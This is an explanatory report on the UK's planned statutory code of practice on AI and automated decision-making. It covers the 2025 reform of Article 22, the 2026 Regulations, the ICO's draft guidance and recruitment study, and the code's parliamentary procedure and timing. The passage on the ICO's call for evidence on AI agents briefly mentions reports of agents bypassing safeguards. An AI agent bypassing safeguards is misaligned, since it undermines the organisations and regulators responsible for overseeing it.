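# The UK's planned statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making

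## What is the code, and what must it cover?

Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the United Kingdom's data protection regulator to write a code of practice on artificial intelligence (AI) and automated decision-making. The code will guide organisations on how they may use personal data when they build or use AI systems, and when they leave an important decision about someone to a machine. Unlike the regulator's usual guidance, it will be a statutory code, which courts and the regulator itself must take into account. The regulator has yet to publish the code, and in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November, it still listed its AI and automated decision-making guidance as forthcoming. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026*, an issue of a trade journal, carried an article on what to expect from the code.

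### The regulator and its vocabulary

Until 30 September 2026 the regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a "corporation sole" in which one person, the Information Commissioner, held all the powers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the 2025 Act) moved those powers to a new body, the Information Commission, whose executive and non-executive members take decisions together. The new body still uses the initials ICO. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), the regulator's role, responsibilities and powers are unchanged, so the Commission also took over the job of writing the code. It began work under an interim chief executive, Paul Arnold, with seven new non-executive members and the search for a chair still under way.

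Personal data is information about an identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and processing is nearly anything it does with the data, from collecting it to deleting it. Every controller needs a lawful basis for its processing, such as consent, the needs of a contract, or "legitimate interests", which applies when the organisation has a good reason that the person's interests do not override. Special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion, needs a further justification. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates something about a person, for example how likely they are to repay a debt. These rules are in the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that the country kept from the EU after Brexit, and in the Data Protection Act 2018 (the 2018 Act), which adds separate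 regimes for the police and for the intelligence services.

### The old rule on automated decisions and the new one

Automated decision-making (ADM) here means making a significant decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement. The old rule, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, gave people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision had legal or similarly significant effects (text reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling*). There were exceptions for decisions that were necessary for a contract with the person, required or authorised by domestic law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Although Article 22 was worded as a right, it worked as a ban. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* told organisations that they could make such decisions only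 where an exception applied.

The government thought Article 22 too complex and wanted fewer hurdles for businesses that use AI, as the law firm Travers Smith explains in *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Section 80 of the 2025 Act therefore replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that it does not apply to earlier decisions.

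Article 22A of the UK GDPR defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Travers Smith give rejecting a job applicant, refusing credit and deciding eligibility for welfare benefits as typical cases. Sorting customer service tickets or recommending television programmes will usually not be significant. The ICO turns these definitions into a three-part test. The rules on automated decision-making apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and it is solely automated. The rest of data protection law applies even if the test is not met.

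Article 22B keeps something close to the old ban for special category data. A controller may not make a significant, solely automated decision based even partly on such data unless one of two conditions holds. The first is that the decision rests entirely on data whose use the person has explicitly consented to. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and the processing also meets the UK GDPR's test of substantial public interest. Article 22B also bars a controller from fully automating a significant decision if any of the processing behind it relies on "recognised legitimate interests". These are purposes listed under the 2025 Act, such as detecting crime, for which a controller need not weigh its interests against the individual's.

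For everything that remains, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The controller must

- give people information about the significant automated decisions it has taken about them;
- let them make representations about those decisions;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest the decisions.

The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the distinction between human involvement and human intervention critical. Involvement happens while the decision is being made and determines whether the automated decision-making rules apply, whereas intervention is a remedy after a machine has decided.

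Article 22D lets ministers adjust much of this by regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. They can declare whether a given kind of human role is meaningful or a given kind of decision is significant, and they can add to the safeguards. Sections 50A to 50D of the 2018 Act set parallel rules for the police, with two differences. Only adverse effects make a police decision significant, and a force may withhold the safeguards for listed reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

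### One loan application

Suppose a bank's software refuses an online application for a personal loan without anyone at the bank looking at the application. The refusal is a significant decision. The ICO has long used a similar example, a computer's decision on a mortgage application.

Under Article 22 the bank had to fit the refusal into one of the three exceptions. It could ask every applicant for explicit consent, which people can refuse or withdraw. The more natural route was to argue that the automated decision was necessary for entering into a contract, but a bank that could have used a loan officer instead was open to challenge. Since February 2026 the bank can rely on its legitimate interests instead, provided it offers the four safeguards. These overlap with the old article, which already entitled applicants in contract and consent cases to obtain human intervention, give their point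 of view and contest the result. The reform therefore makes it easier for the bank to automate the refusal, but changes little about what happens to this applicant afterwards.

Small changes to the facts change which rule applies to the bank. If the software takes account of a health condition, Article 22B applies and the bank again needs consent or a substantial public interest. If the software runs a fraud check and the bank relies on the list of recognised legitimate interests to justify it, the bank seems unable to fully automate the decision. If a loan officer reviews the file and can change the outcome before it takes effect, the decision is no longer ADM and the applicant is not entitled to the four safeguards. If that review is not real, the bank may be breaking the rules, for which fines run to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Arnold & Porter,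 *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

### How the government came to promise a code

The promise arose from unease about this reform. Hansard's *Report (1st Day) (Continued)* (2025) records the House of Lords debate of 21 January 2025, when the bill that became the 2025 Act was at report stage. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones objected that the bill's ADM clause left individuals to enforce their rights, whereas the old law had made companies show why automation was permissible. He also pointed out that the stricter rule covered only special category data. Decisions based on someone's postcode, nationality or sex would get the weaker protection, although they can be just as discriminatory.

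Clement-Jones tabled Amendment 33, which would have deleted the whole clause. It was a probing amendment, a device for getting a minister to put assurances on the record. According to its explanatory statement, it sought assurances about a forthcoming ICO code on automated decisions. Ministers had evidently mentioned a code in private. Earlier in the evening, Clement-Jones had said he wanted to know whether the code would explain how to apply the safeguards and define meaningful human involvement, and what redress and how much transparency it would require.

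The House debated it together with Amendment 41, from the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron, a longtime campaigner for children's online safety. Her amendment, in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* papers, called for a separate code on children and AI, with "standards of fairness and ethical practice in the use of children's data". She gave examples of avoidable harm, including a 2021 case in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a 10-year-old to touch a live plug with a coin. She said companies had fixed such faults afterwards, and she wanted them to think about children beforehand. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, supported her and cited as a precedent the existing code on age-appropriate design of online services, which Harding believed had changed how technology companies behave. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservative front bench, supported the aim but disliked the amendment's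 references to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

Lord Vallance, the minister, conceded the principle and said the government would use secondary legislation to require the ICO to write a code on "AI and solely automated decision-making", as an early priority once the bill became law. The code would include guidance on protecting people, including children. He declined to specify its contents further, saying that the ICO was independent and should have time to form a view of the scope. When Kidron asked how the regulator would learn what Parliament wanted, Vallance answered that the debate would make it clear to the ICO that it should take the discussion into account. Clement-Jones withdrew his amendment, calling the ADM clause "probably the weakest link in the Bill" and saying the code would considerably repair it.

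The ICO made its own commitment to a code in June 2025, the month the bill received Royal Assent. Its AI and biometrics strategy, *Preventing harm, promoting trust*, put a statutory code for organisations "developing or deploying AI and automated decision-making" first among its plans. The reasoning was mostly about trust. The strategy cites surveys in which 64% of people expected employers to rely too heavily on AI in recruitment, and concern about the use of AI to decide welfare eligibility rose from 44% to 59% in two years. Only 8% of UK organisations reported using AI decision-making tools on personal information in 2024. The ICO linked this low figure to public concern, arguing that people are less likely to use systems they do not trust and that organisations are less likely to adopt them when unsure of the law. Adoption might also be low for other reasons, such as cost or lack of need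 for the tools, which the surveys do not rule out.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reported at the time that the ICO had also promised "clear and practical guidance" on three themes: transparency and explainability, bias and discrimination, and rights and redress. These match Clement-Jones's questions fairly well, except that none mentions meaningful human involvement by name. The ICO meant to publish the code within a year but missed that deadline.

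### What the 2026 Regulations require

The legal duty to prepare the code did not arise until the following spring. Section 124A of the 2018 Act, inserted by the 2025 Act, lets the Secretary of State instruct the regulator to prepare a code on any relevant topic, as Reed Smith explain. Early in 2026, the ICO told the government that it had "worked closely" with officials on the scope of the legislation it needed, according to Slaughter and May's summary of its letter. The Secretary of State made the resulting regulations, Statutory Instrument 2026/425 (the 2026 Regulations), under the 2018 Act on 16 April, laid them before Parliament on 21 April and brought them into force on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. They extend to the whole of the UK.

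The 2026 Regulations became law without a vote, although Vallance had told the Lords that the legislation "will have to be approved by both Houses of Parliament". UK Parliament's record classes them as "made negative", which means that they would stand unless one House annulled them. The Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which sifts such instruments, gave them a paragraph for information in its *2nd Report* (2026), while drawing two other sets of regulations to the House's special attention. Peers who had dropped their amendments in January 2025 in exchange for a say over the scope therefore had less say than Vallance had described.

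The instrument has only three regulations, and the first is formal. Under regulation 2(1), which Shadow AI Watch quotes, the Commissioner "must prepare an appropriate code of practice" with guidance on good practice in processing personal data when developing and using AI and automated decision-making. Because the guidance must cover development as well as use, a company that trains a model on personal data falls within the code's subject matter even if it never makes a decision about anyone.

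Regulation 2(2) requires the code to include guidance on good practice in processing children's personal data, the only compulsory topic. Kidron had asked for a separate code, but this guidance will be part of a general one. However, the duty is not confined to products made for children. The existing children's code applies to online services that children are likely to use, whereas this wording would also cover a recruitment tool that scores a 16-year-old's application for a Saturday job.

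Regulation 2(3) takes its definition of ADM from the two provisions that determine when the safeguards apply, section 50C(1) of the 2018 Act and Article 22C(1) of the UK GDPR. The code therefore uses the test for ADM that Parliament set in 2025, for police forces as well as for businesses and other public bodies. That test doesn't depend on AI, so a simple set of rules in a spreadsheet is ADM if it refuses people loans with no human involved.

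Regulation 3 bars the panel that will examine the draft code from considering national security. The explanatory note says the government prepared no full impact assessment because it expected no significant impact from the instrument itself. The regulator must assess the code's impact when preparing the code.

The instrument does not define AI. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government and data, explained why in a letter of 21 April 2026 to the House of Commons committee that covers technology (*Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data*, 2026). He wrote that there was "no single agreed upon definition of AI", so the instrument offered none, and the ICO could address whatever issues it saw fit. The government kept the whole instrument short for similar reasons. It drafted "at a high level" so that the ICO, as an independent regulator, could decide what to include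 and keep up with a technology that changes quickly.

Leaving AI undefined is defensible, since a definition from early 2026 might have aged badly, but it means the regulator must decide what counts as AI. Suppose a loan officer at the bank makes a real decision with the help of a decades-old statistical scorecard. The ADM half of the code does not cover this case, because a person decides. The AI half covers it only if the regulator counts the scorecard as AI. The regulator also has discretion over Clement-Jones's questions. The 2026 Regulations do not require the regulator to define meaningful human involvement or to address any of its own three themes.

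Some limits on the code are outside the regulator's control. The code cannot create new obligations. Murray described such codes as "authoritative, non-binding guidance" on existing duties, and Arnold & Porter also read the code as imposing nothing new on business. It also covers only personal data, so it cannot address AI harms that involve none. On the same evening in January 2025, Camrose tried to add five general principles for AI, including safety and robustness, to the ADM clause, arguing that a system could comply with data protection law and still violate them. The Lords rejected the proposal by 112 votes to 79.

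The code also excludes the intelligence services, because it covers the UK GDPR and the 2018 Act except for Part 4, which governs processing by MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Their rules on automated decisions are looser than the ones the code will explain. Under section 96, as amended by the 2025 Act, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore falls outside the rule if an officer had that opportunity, even if the officer never used it.

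## What do the regulator's drafts suggest the code will say?

The closest thing to a preview of the code is a draft of ordinary guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO wrote in the introduction that the guidance would inform the code. Its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), published earlier in March, said the guidance would inform "parts of" the code. This narrower description is more accurate because the code must also cover the development and use of AI. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* calls the draft a good indicator of the positions that will appear in the code, though those positions may still change.

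The regulator has not yet finalised this guidance, and the old version stays available until it does. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published alongside the draft, is a finished report on how employers use automated hiring tools. In its October 2026 paper on AI agents, the regulator only asks for evidence.

### The tests in the draft guidance

The UK GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the ICO reads the word broadly in its draft, as a conclusion that follows some analysis and may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. But a system makes a decision only if it does the analysis itself. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the software is only applying a human decision. A lettings platform does make a decision if it weighs someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour before blocking a lease.

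Under this reading, the ADM rules do not cover some simple automation, such as a spreadsheet that refuses loans to everyone under 18, because it only applies a rule. If the spreadsheet instead adds up points for income, debts and past repayments, it evaluates the applicant, and the rules cover its refusals. This distinction may be hard to maintain, since enough yes-or-no rules can sort people almost as finely as a score. Parliament did not include the distinction in the 2025 Act, and the regulator could change it in the code.

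Refusing a visa or setting a tax bill has a legal effect, so either counts as a significant decision. The ICO lists nine areas to check for effects of similar weight, including finances, work, health, housing and reputation. It also lists behaviour and choices, which broadens the category considerably. Dynamic pricing may qualify, and so may a children's game that profiles its players and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. If the same automated decision matters greatly to some people and hardly at all to others, the organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can tell the two groups apart.

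The test of meaningful human involvement gets the most detail. A human reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these conditions for every person. Spot checks aren't enough, because people whose cases aren't checked still get a purely automated decision. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. An HR manager who looks at clocking-in records and then decides to warn an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved. The organisation should record what the human did, and should check decisions that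 rely on profiling more closely, because a reviewer may struggle to explain or question a profile.

If a decision counts as automated decision-making (ADM), the organisation must explain that particular decision to the person it affects. A general privacy notice isn't enough. In a loan example from the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The organisation should also disclose whether it used profiling and whether another company's data influenced the result. Its system should leave an audit trail of the key points in the decision.

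The explanation has to tell people how to challenge the decision. The organisation has to respond to a challenge within a month, but can take up to two more months if the request is complex. The human reviewer should see everything the system used and any new evidence the person sends. The ICO also wants organisations to track how often reviewers change the result, since frequent reversals may mean the system is faulty.

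### An invented example: 1,000 job applicants

Suppose a retailer uses a tool to score the written answers of 1,000 applicants to its graduate scheme. The tool emails a rejection to the 800 who score below a pass mark, and nobody reads their applications. It sends the other 200 applications to a recruiter.

The tool evaluates what each applicant wrote, so it makes a decision about all 1,000, and that decision is significant for each of them. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, older guidance that is due for an update, treats both shortlisting and rejection as significant decisions. Nobody was involved in rejecting the 800, so those rejections are plainly ADM.

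The 200 applicants who got through are a less obvious case. No human decided to let them through either, and the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* counts a tool as mere decision support only if a human makes every decision about who goes on to the next stage. On a strict reading, the first sift is therefore ADM for all 1,000 applicants, although the 200 have little reason to complain about it. Whether the recruiter's next decision is ADM is a separate question.

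| What the recruiter does | Is the decision ADM? |
|---|---|
| Reads all 200 applications, weighs the scores against the CVs and makes up their own mind | No |
| Invites the 20 highest scorers to interview and rejects the other 180 unread | Yes |
| Chooses whom to hire after face-to-face interviews | No |
| Reads 50 of the 800 low-scoring applications before the rejections go out | Yes for the other 750 |
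| Reads all 800 before the rejections go out, and can rescue any of them | No |
| Rereads a rejected application only if the applicant complains | Yes, because the review comes after the decision |
| Sets the pass mark and does nothing else | Yes |

The answer depends much more on what the recruiter reads, and when, than on who issues the rejection. A recruiter who rejects the 180 manually has still made no real decision about them. To avoid the ADM rules, the retailer would need someone to read all 800 applications, which takes 40 hours at three minutes each, and it presumably bought the tool to save that time. It can instead accept that the rejections are ADM, send each of the 800 an explanation of their own result, and have someone ready to review the cases of those who object.

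If the tool had instead rejected the 800 applicants because they answered "no" when asked whether they had the right to work in the UK, the ICO would say that the tool had made no decision. The retailer would then owe them none of the ADM safeguards.

### What the ICO found when it asked employers

The ICO has already used these tests on employers. It gathered evidence for *Recruitment rewired* between March 2025 and January 2026, using the method described in the study's *Introduction*. To find employers, staff searched the web and read customer case studies on the websites of more than ten tool suppliers. They narrowed the list by checking employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of ADM, then chose a range of sectors, suppliers and hiring stages. They contacted 37 employers, met 16 by video and corresponded with 21 by email. Employers sent privacy notices, risk assessments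 and records of their processing, and some demonstrated their tools.

Most of the employers thought the ADM rules didn't apply to them because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably using ADM anyway. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter describes how managers with many applications to review tended to study the best candidates and reject the rest with little scrutiny. One employer's tool sorted candidates into red, amber and green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrated on the greens, read some of the ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counted the red rejections as automated decision-making. Two applicants for the same job could therefore be treated differently in law, because a person had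 assessed one while the tool had in effect rejected the other.

Employers who believed they were outside the rules had rarely put the safeguards in place. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* chapter describes a privacy policy in which an employer listed the candidate's rights but said only that screening "may be automated". Another employer used a chatbot to conduct first interviews and decide who met a human. The employer told rejected candidates they could ask for human intervention but had no process for handling the requests. Many firms had also assumed that a privacy notice could replace an individual explanation. Employers reported that rejected candidates rarely challenged a decision, and the ICO said it could not tell why from its evidence. Candidates may have had little reason to ask for a human because they didn't know a machine had rejected them.

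The sample is too small and selective to show how common any of this is. The ICO picked employers that already looked likely to be using ADM, so the figure of 16 out of 37 cannot be generalised to British employers. Participation was voluntary, and the study was not an audit. The ICO's *Key findings* describes the results as a "snapshot". The study did not look at outcomes, so it cannot show whether any candidate wrongly lost a job. The ICO also cites a larger survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely, but they were describing their own practice and may not have had the legal test in mind.

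The study found that a good number of employers counted a manager's click as meaningful involvement, even though these employers had cooperated and many had risk assessments on file. Less careful employers probably do no better. The study also makes it likely that the code will keep the strict test, because the ICO presented the test as a clarification of its existing position and has already told employers to change their practice based on it.

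### What the code must add on AI

The draft covers much less than the code must. The ICO wrote it for organisations that carry out ADM under the UK GDPR and refers police forces to separate guidance, but the code must also cover the police. Little of the draft is useful to a company that builds a model but makes no decisions about people.

Ministers did not define AI, but the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) offers a clue to how the regulator might. It describes AI as machine-learning techniques that learn from patterns in past data to make predictions, classify things or generate new data. If the code kept that description, a lender's old statistical scorecard might well count as AI, provided someone had fitted it to past repayments, but a set of rules written by hand would not. The description suits a chapter introducing automated decision-making, but it is loose for a code that has to tell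 organisations whether they are covered.

On 8 October 2026, the regulator opened a call for evidence on AI agents, newer systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision instead of just answering questions. An agent might look up a customer, update the record and send a follow-up email, choosing the steps for itself. The call covered six themes and ran until 20 November (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The regulator had also contacted several developers after reports that agents were bypassing safeguards.

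The regulator's position on accountability is already firm. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reported this as a strong warning that companies remain responsible for personal data even when the technology acts by itself. Heaton adds that responsibility lies mostly with the business that uses the agent rather than the company that built it.

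The tests in the draft guidance would apply to agents without much adjustment, but they would be harder to use. Suppose the retailer replaces its scoring tool with an agent that reads the applications, searches for more information about the candidates, draws up a shortlist and sends the rejections. A manager's approval of the plan at the start is close to designing the system, which doesn't count as involvement. The rejections would fall outside the ADM rules only if someone reviewed each one before the agent sent it. The retailer would also need a more detailed audit trail, which should show what the agent considered at each key point and, if it weighed alternatives, why it dropped them.

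Organisations also have to identify which step is the decision. The ICO warns in the draft that an organisation that gets this wrong will easily make mistakes about human involvement. With an agent, the step that determines the outcome for a candidate could be an early one that nobody thought of as a decision, such as the choice of search terms. The code would be more useful if it worked through a case like this.

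In its report on online advertising, the ICO applied existing law to language models and agents under seven headings, including accountability, user choice, profiling, transparency and assurance across the supply chain. The code cannot create new duties, so it will probably treat agents in a similar way, explaining existing obligations with new examples.

On the same day as the call for evidence, the regulator announced the results of its talks with developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Heaton names ten developers that have changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The regulator expects developers to explain more clearly how they use personal information to train models, and to give people better ways to exercise their rights. *UK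 ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit to abide by* (Burt, 2026) covers the commitments alongside the wider data protection risks of foundation models and agents.

The regulator says it will check that the companies keep their promises. It also accepts that it has not solved some problems, including how someone can get their details removed from a model after training. The ADM safeguards don't help with this, because a person whose data was used to train a model is complaining about the training and has no decision to contest. In March the ICO was preparing policy positions for developers and had commissioned research on the harms that can arise across a model's life. That work is a more likely basis for this part of the code than the ADM guidance.

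### Bias, explanations and children

The draft ADM guidance has no separate chapter on bias, on explaining complex models or on children. All three come up, but mostly as risks for an organisation to think about.

On bias, the ICO warns that a system can reproduce the inequalities in its training data, and that a profile that is accurate for a group can be wrong about one of its members. It asks organisations to consider individual circumstances. The chapter with this advice gives no way to measure bias and sets no level of disparity at which an organisation should stop using a system. *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, part of the ICO's recruitment study, is more practical. For instance, employers could ask a supplier which demographic groups were in the training data and run their own trials before relying on a tool.

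At a roundtable for the study, trade unions and civil society groups argued that employers should routinely monitor and report on aggregated data rather than ask whether particular people were treated fairly. They have a good case, because a woman among the retailer's 800 could receive a full account of which answers lost her marks and still not know that the tool passed men at twice the rate of women. A code that relied on individual explanations would therefore miss a good deal of discrimination.

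The duty to explain is strict as drafted. An organisation must understand the rules or factors behind a decision well enough to explain them to the person. Yet the ICO acknowledges that machine learning can make decisions hard to explain or justify, and its chapter on the safeguards gives no method for reliably explaining a complex model's decisions. The chapter also doesn't address employers whose suppliers cannot or will not provide an explanation. Read literally, the draft would stop those employers from using the tool for ADM. The ICO should state in the code whether it intends this or would accept an approximate explanation, and how approximate that explanation could be.

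Children are the one subject that the 2026 Regulations require the code to cover, but the ICO has left most of the work for later, writing in the draft that it would take children's interests "further into account" when developing the code. For now, an organisation that uses ADM to influence children must consider the impact on them and decide whether it amounts to a significant effect. The examples are mainly about persuasion, such as behavioural advertising and a game that keeps children playing. They are less useful to an employer whose tool turns down a 16-year-old for a Saturday job. The ICO notes that children may be less able to understand or challenge a decision, but its chapter on the safeguards doesn't explain how to word a rejection for a 16-year-old or whether a parent can contest it on the child's behalf.

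## How will the code be made, when is it due, and what force will it have?

A statutory code, unlike ordinary guidance that the regulator can publish at any time, has to go through stages set out in the 2018 Act, which involve a panel of outsiders, a minister and both Houses of Parliament. The code is still near the start of this process. As of early December 2026, the regulator does not appear to have published a draft or opened a consultation on the code itself.

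### The stages in the 2018 Act

Section 92 of the 2025 Act, *Codes of practice for the processing of personal data*, added the consultation rules to the 2018 Act as section 124A. Before preparing the code, the regulator must consult the Secretary of State. It must also consult trade associations, the people whose data is at stake and groups that represent them, but only those it considers appropriate. The law therefore doesn't guarantee a public consultation on a draft, though the regulator will probably hold one. It did so for its code on data sharing, according to the ICO's 2021 impact assessment of that code. Nobody can block the code at this stage. The law sets no deadline for finishing it, whereas Parliament gave the ICO 18 months when it ordered the children's code in 2018.

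The regulator must also publish an assessment of who the code is likely to affect and how. This duty, in section 124C (*Impact assessments for codes of practice*), took full effect in August 2025, but the ICO was already writing such assessments. They can lack detail. In its 2023 impact assessment of its journalism code, the ICO said it could not accurately estimate the scale of the effects, and concluded that the benefits would probably outweigh any costs. Employers would learn little from a similar assessment of the AI code about what they will have to spend. The code can legally go ahead even if the assessment is unfavourable.

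An expert panel must then consider the draft code. Parliament introduced this step in the 2025 Act, so the children's code and the data sharing code did not go through it. Section 124B requires the regulator to appoint both experts in the subject and people the code is likely to affect, or their representatives. For this code, the panel could include machine learning specialists, employers, trade unions and children's charities. The Act sets no minimum number of members. Before the panel starts work, the regulator must publish the draft, name the members and explain how and why it chose them. If the regulator has not held a public consultation on a draft, the public will first see the text at this point.

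The panel discusses the draft and writes a report within a reasonable period that the regulator sets. The regulator then makes the changes it thinks appropriate and publishes the revised draft, the report or a summary of it, and its reasons for rejecting any change the panel recommended. The panel can't veto the code, and the regulator has no duty to respond if the panel reports late. But having to give reasons in public should make it harder for the regulator to dismiss a well-argued objection.

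Ministers have more power over this stage than the panel does. The Secretary of State can change the panel's procedure for a code of this type, or remove the panel entirely, by making regulations that need no vote in Parliament. The government has already used this power once, in regulation 3 of the 2026 Regulations, to keep national security out of the panel's remit, as SCL's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026) notes.

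The regulation gives no reason for this restriction. The likely reason is that the panel will consist of outsiders and the regulator must publish at least a summary of their report, which makes the panel a poor place to discuss how counter-terrorism police use personal data. Since the code already excludes the intelligence services, the restriction matters mainly for police forces and government departments whose work involves national security. It applies only to the panel, so the regulator can still include a passage on counter-terrorism policing in the code without the panel's scrutiny.

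Section 125 of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs the final stages. The regulator submits the finished code to the Secretary of State, who must lay it before Parliament. This section gives the Secretary of State no power to reject or rewrite the code, but sets no deadline for laying it. Either House then has 40 days to resolve not to approve the code. If one does, the regulator can't issue it and must prepare another version. The 40 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or between sessions, or when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days. A code that reaches Parliament just before the summer recess may therefore have to wait until the autumn.

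If neither House objects, the regulator must issue the code, which comes into force 21 days later. The code can therefore come into force about two months after it is laid before Parliament, at the earliest.

Amendments must go through the same stages, including the panel and the 40 days. This is awkward for a code about AI, which may need frequent updates. The regulator could keep the code fairly general and cover newer systems in ordinary guidance, which it can revise by itself. It already plans separate guidance on AI agents, according to the ICO's May 2026 response to government.

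### Promises and events

The regulator has missed most of the dates it has given for this work.

| Step | When it was expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on draft ADM guidance | Autumn 2025, later winter 2025/26 | Ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 |
| The code | Within a year of June 2025 | No draft so far |
| Regulations requiring the code | No date given | In force on 12 May 2026 |
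| Final ADM guidance | Summer 2026 | Still forthcoming on 13 November 2026 |
| New AI strategy | "In the coming months" from 29 May 2026 | No sign of it by early December |
| Call for evidence on AI agents | 8 October to 20 November 2026 | Closed on 20 November |
| Entry into force of the code | 2027 | Pending |

The ICO's *Our plan of action*, part of its June 2025 strategy, committed the regulator to "develop" the code during 2025/26. Pinsent Masons reported this as a plan to publish within the year, and most readers would have understood it that way. Read literally, the commitment was met because the ICO did start work, but organisations were still left waiting for the code.

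Part of the delay was outside the ICO's control. It had no legal duty to prepare the code until ministers made the regulations, which took them ten months from the passing of the 2025 Act. In March 2026 the ICO said its own preparation was under way while the government was still developing the regulations. The wait for regulations doesn't explain why the consultation on ADM guidance was late, because ordinary guidance doesn't need them. The ICO may have wanted to wait for the new ADM rules, which took effect in February 2026, but it had originally planned to consult before then.

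The regulator has since given no date. Its May response listed developing the code among its work for 2026/27 and left the details to the new AI strategy. Its draft corporate strategy for 2026 to 2028, open for consultation from 10 July to 23 August 2026, included AI and children's data among its priorities, according to *ICO issues draft corporate strategy for consultation* from Privacy Laws & Business. The most specific forecast comes from Arnold & Porter, who wrote in August that the code was not expected to take effect until 2027. They also expected the final ADM guidance that summer, so their dates may already be slipping.

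### How long earlier codes took

Two earlier statutory codes give a rough idea of how long the final stages could take.

| Stage | Children's code | Data sharing code |
|---|---|---|
| ICO finished the text | November 2019 | December 2020 |
| Minister laid it before Parliament | June 2020 | May 2021 |
| ICO issued it | August 2020 | September 2021 |
| Code came into force | 2 September 2020 | 5 October 2021 |

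The children's code and the data sharing code each took nine or ten months to go from finished text to entry into force, although the legal minimum is about two. Much of that time was spent waiting for the minister to lay the code before Parliament, the only one of these stages with no deadline. That wait lasted about seven months for the children's code and about five for the data sharing code. A summer recess then extended the data sharing code's 40-day period in Parliament to almost four months.

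If the AI code moved at the same pace, the regulator would have to finish it by about March 2027 for it to take effect that year. That seems unlikely, because the regulator would first have to publish a draft, appoint the panel, wait for the report and respond to it. But two codes are a small sample, and the children's code was waiting for a minister when the pandemic began. A government keen to give businesses certainty about AI could lay this code before Parliament within days. It would still have to do so by about the start of November 2027, or earlier if a recess intervened, for the code to take effect that year. A 2027 start is therefore possible if a draft appears early in the year, but 2028 looks more likely.

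Organisations may get time to adapt after the code comes into force. The ICO gave online services a further 12 months to adapt to the children's code, and section 124A allows the new code to include transitional arrangements too. If the ICO took the same approach, an employer might have until 2029 to bring its hiring tools into line with the code. The employer would have no such grace period for the ADM rules themselves, because they already apply.

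### Upheaval at the regulator

The regulator has been preparing the code during a difficult year. John Edwards resigned as Information Commissioner in June 2026, the month after the duty to write the code took effect. The barrister Karon Monaghan KC has led a review. The Information Commission then took over while the search for a chair continued. Bishop, Llewellyn and Hewson, of the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describe "a regulator in transition", though they expect the new structure to modernise regulation and enforcement.

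The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology laid the 2026 Regulations, according to UK Parliament's record, but the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport now sponsors the regulator. The procedure does not need to change, because the 2018 Act refers only to "the Secretary of State", which can mean any minister of that rank. But the ministers who receive the code may not be the ones who agreed its scope.

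Neither the regulator nor the law firms following the code appear to have blamed its timing on any of this. The dates don't support that explanation for the early delays either, because Edwards was still in office in February 2026, when the ADM consultation was already late and Slaughter and May described the timing of the code as unclear. There has also been some continuity, since Paul Arnold, who signed the May response as chief executive, stayed on to run the Commission in the interim.

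The changes could still delay the code. The new members will need time to agree on it, and a chair who arrives halfway through the drafting may reasonably want to study it because it will carry the Commission's name.

### Is the code binding?

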